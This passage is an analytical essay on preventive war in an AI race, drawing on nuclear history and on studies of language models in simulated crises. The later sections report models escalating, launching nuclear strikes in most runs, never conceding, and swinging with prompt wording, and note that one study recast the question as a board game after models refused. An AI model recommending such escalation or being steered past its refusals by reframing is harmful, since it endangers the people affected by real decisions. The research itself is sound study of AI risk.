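Rendall and colleagues write that states have gone to war because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin when a strong state expects to decline steeply and attacks while it can still win. Copeland thought that when there are several great powers, a declining state must be much stronger than each of the others before it dares to attack, because it may have to fight them all. When there are two, it may attack even if it is only as strong as its rival. The contest over AI is mainly between two countries, which on Copeland's theory makes it more dangerous than a contest among several.

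In Copeland's theory, the attacker is usually the leading state. In the AI contest, that would be a leader afraid of losing its monopoly, and Burdette and Demelash also thought such a leader was more likely than a laggard to start a war. The theory explains less about why a laggard would attack a state that had already pulled ahead.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to force it to accept international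 control of atomic energy. President Truman neither attacked the Soviet nuclear programme nor threatened war to force such an agreement.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States only a limited advantage. It had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and they did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. American intelligence also thought there was plenty of time, because it estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953.

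Officials considered preventive war again in NSC-68, a review of American strategy written after the Soviet test. They rejected it, partly because they doubted that an attack would make the Soviet Union give in and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

The condition for attacking is p(V + L) > (1 − p)c. In 1949 the chance of success, p, was low, and the harm from failure, c, was a war for Europe. The loss from giving way, L, was also limited, because a Soviet bomb would end the American monopoly but not American independence. The case therefore supports the view that fighting loses more than it gains, but only for a prize of moderate size.

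In June 1946 the American delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority's inspections and controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side would go first, which is a simple case of the commitment problem. The talks failed, but war did not follow because both sides could tolerate the result.

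### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues use the crisis as evidence that a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The missiles were a much smaller threat than such an advantage would be. American military chiefs told the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that the missiles substantially changed the strategic balance, but McNamara thought they did not change it at all.

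The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba that its own defence secretary considered militarily unimportant. President Kennedy had publicly warned against such missiles and feared the consequences of seeming weak. If governments will take that risk for their credibility, they might well take it for their survival.

Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviet Union would have gone to war over Cuba at between one in three and even. Taking a one in three risk of war to avoid some other loss makes sense only if the war would be less than three times as bad as the loss. Hardly anyone would say that of a nuclear war compared with leaving Soviet missiles in Cuba. Either the risk looked smaller to Kennedy during the crisis, or he was not weighing harms as this calculation assumes. Either possibility is a problem for anyone who expects the destructiveness of nuclear war to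 keep rivals from fighting over AI.

Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and the crisis ended in a bargain. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for a public promise not to invade the island and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. American planes could photograph the missiles leaving Cuba. Each side also kept enough nuclear weapons to make the other regret cheating. A deal with a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would lack that deterrent.

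### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The clearest preventive attacks have hit countries that had no nuclear weapons. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, feared that an Iraqi bomb could bring a second Holocaust, so L was about as large as it could be. Iraq was busy fighting Iran, had no border with Israel and could not threaten nuclear retaliation, so c was small. Israel wanted nothing that Iraq had, so V was zero and it attacked only to avoid a loss. Katzke and Futerman expect a state facing a rival's superintelligence project to behave the same way.

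The UN Security Council condemned the raid, but Iraq did not strike back at the time. It went on to build a larger secret nuclear programme, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. Destroying a facility may only persuade a rival to hide the next one better.

Israel's leaders had long feared an Iranian bomb, and had considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites for more than a decade before they did so in June 2025. By then an attack was less risky, because in the previous year Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences. The United States, which had been negotiating with Iran about its nuclear programme, joined in by bombing three nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. American officials disagreed about whether the strikes had set the programme back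 by months or by years.

In two other cases, the United States held back from attacking. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action against China's nuclear programme, without success. Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack the next year, and China tested a bomb a few weeks later. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor complex. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, so a war could have been extremely bloody even without nuclear weapons. The United States and North Korea made a deal instead, under which North Korea froze its reactors in return for fuel and new reactors. The deal broke down in 2002 and 2003, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

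In these cases, governments generally attacked where they expected weak retaliation and held back where they expected a major war. Bargaining delayed North Korea's bomb but did not prevent it, and it did not protect Iran from attack.

There are only a handful of cases, though, and the United States or Israel made the decision in each. A decision not to attack is also hard to interpret. Truman's government held back because it doubted that an attack would work, because it had few bombs, and because some officials thought a surprise attack was wrong. An estimate of expected losses alone could not separate these reasons. A bigger difficulty is that none of these governments faced both a threat to its country's survival and an enemy capable of devastating retaliation. Begin feared for Israel's survival, but his enemy could do little in return. Kennedy faced an enemy that could destroy American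 cities, but the missiles did not threaten American independence. A country behind in the AI contest might face a threat to its survival from a nuclear-armed rival.

### People in simulated AI races

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game whose players play the main actors in the AI race, including the governments of the United States and China. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. They also found that technology companies tended to race each other, stressing safety to governments while often neglecting it internally.

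*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants face a sudden crisis involving AGI and work out what it means for the United States, with someone playing the national security adviser. These exercises have the narrower aim of preparing the American government, so they are better for finding gaps in its plans than for estimating how often a rival would attack.

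### Language models as leaders of nuclear powers

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that put five language models through simulated wargames. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Their actions did not have to match their announcements.

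At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for military targets on the battlefield, in 95% of games (20 of 21). Payne gives the same percentage for games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) mentions only threats. Both figures can be right, since Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two games a rule that simulated accidents raised a slightly less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum.

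Threats seldom worked. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions, even when it was losing badly.

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve ended at a fixed turn between the 12th and the 20th. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games and never beat another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. The theory of repeated contests predicts this change when both sides know which round is the last. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different stories, such as an enemy plot to overthrow the government, which may explain part of the change.

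Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. In Hawk-Dove terms, these rules made the prize worth much more than the losses from fighting, and the players fought.

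Some of the reasoning he found in the models also came from his own scenarios. In games about a rising power and a declining one, the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted, as Copeland would expect. But Claude, playing the rising power, reasoned that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". In another scenario, he told each leader that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate.

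The lack of concessions may not be evidence against the view that rivals bargain. The models could propose a ceasefire, but the game had no procedure for agreeing on one or for dividing the territory, and giving ground only brought a side closer to losing.

### Changing the goal or the wording

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a similar crisis without telling the models what to aim for. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had an old and bitter border dispute. The models avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

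Better weapons had little effect, even though they raised Red's chance of winning. An explicit goal, which raised the value of winning, had a large effect. That fits the Hawk-Dove account, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also do not know which difference from Payne's set-up mattered. One difference is that their models wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list.

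The closest test of an actual nuclear monopoly is in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Two fictional countries compete for a resource, and the model advises the only one with nuclear weapons. Touchent scripted nine rounds of rising tension and asked the model for a decision in the tenth and last. A launch destroys the rival and wins at once, with no possible retaliation, so C is zero. Touchent tested nine models 30 times in each of three situations. The table gives the share of English-language runs in which the model launched.

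| Model | Losing badly | Level | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |

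Most models used their monopoly even when they were about to win without it. Launching still removed the last doubt about winning, and the instructions, which did not mention civilians or ethics, said that the country's leaders expected a win. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly.

The exceptions matter because the payoffs don't explain them. Claude Opus launched when it was losing but never when it was tied, although a launch would have guaranteed victory. Similarly, some people in property experiments take less than they could from a victim who cannot respond.

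Small changes of wording affected the results as much as the strategic situation did. When Claude Sonnet was winning easily, it launched in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese ones. Touchent then added an instruction to reason only in English, and the launch rate rose to 93%. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Switching the reasoning language from English to Japanese therefore lowered Sonnet's rate by 56 percentage points, nearly the same as the 57-point drop from losing badly to winning easily. Models that launched almost every time in English did so in Japanese too.

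### Advice to real states

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of a few courses of action in each of 151 scenarios, with no game to win. They put real countries in the decision-maker's place and repeated each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

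Some versions added a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. Under the theory, a threat to survival should make fighting much more attractive. The share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by at most 8 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant in only three of the eight models. The country's identity made more difference, with the share averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

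In another 25 scenarios, the models recommended how strongly to intervene against someone else's nuclear programme, the choice Israel faced in 1981. In most answers they chose a middle level. DeepSeek chose the strongest level most often, in 9% of answers, and Claude almost never did. Every scenario described an existential threat, so these figures cannot show whether the threat made the models more forceful.

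GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the larger experiments, so its record shows how much the set-up matters.

| Experiment | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend an action to a real state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Beat a rival within 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Beat a rival before a fixed turn | Every game |
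| Touchent, in English | Win a board game against a rival that cannot retaliate | Every answer |

Part of the gap arises because one figure counts games and the other counts answers. A model that chose nuclear use in 2% of its answers would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. This difference in counting cannot explain the jump to nuclear use in every game under a deadline.

A single run is also a poor guide to how any model will answer. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of their escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

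### Whether a prompt can stand in for real stakes

A language model loses nothing when it is destroyed in these games, so the results show how it responds to a written description of a prize. Touchent found that equivalent descriptions can lead to opposite decisions. Jensen and colleagues point out that models may shape the analysis that reaches leaders, even though seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sensitivity to wording is a danger when models supply that analysis. The experiments are much weaker as evidence of how governments would behave.

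An earlier study that Payne cites found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compared models with people in strategic games. All fifteen found some difference, but its direction depended on the game. For example, GPT-3.5 shared money more fairly than people do, and models came closer than people to the theoretically best play in a guessing game. The review found no such comparison for contests in which both sides spend resources to win a prize, which are the games most like a fight.

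Some researchers have given models the Hawk-Dove game or a similar one, but not in a way that tests the threshold. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a single-round version with V = 4 and C = 6, where the prize is worth less than the fight. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) raises the stakes of a prisoner's dilemma by multiplying every payoff by the same number. This doesn't change the best move, just as doubling both V and C wouldn't change V/C. To test the threshold, an experimenter would have to keep the wording fixed, assign the roles of owner and intruder, and raise V alone until it passed C. Models that follow the payoffs should stop respecting ownership at about that point.
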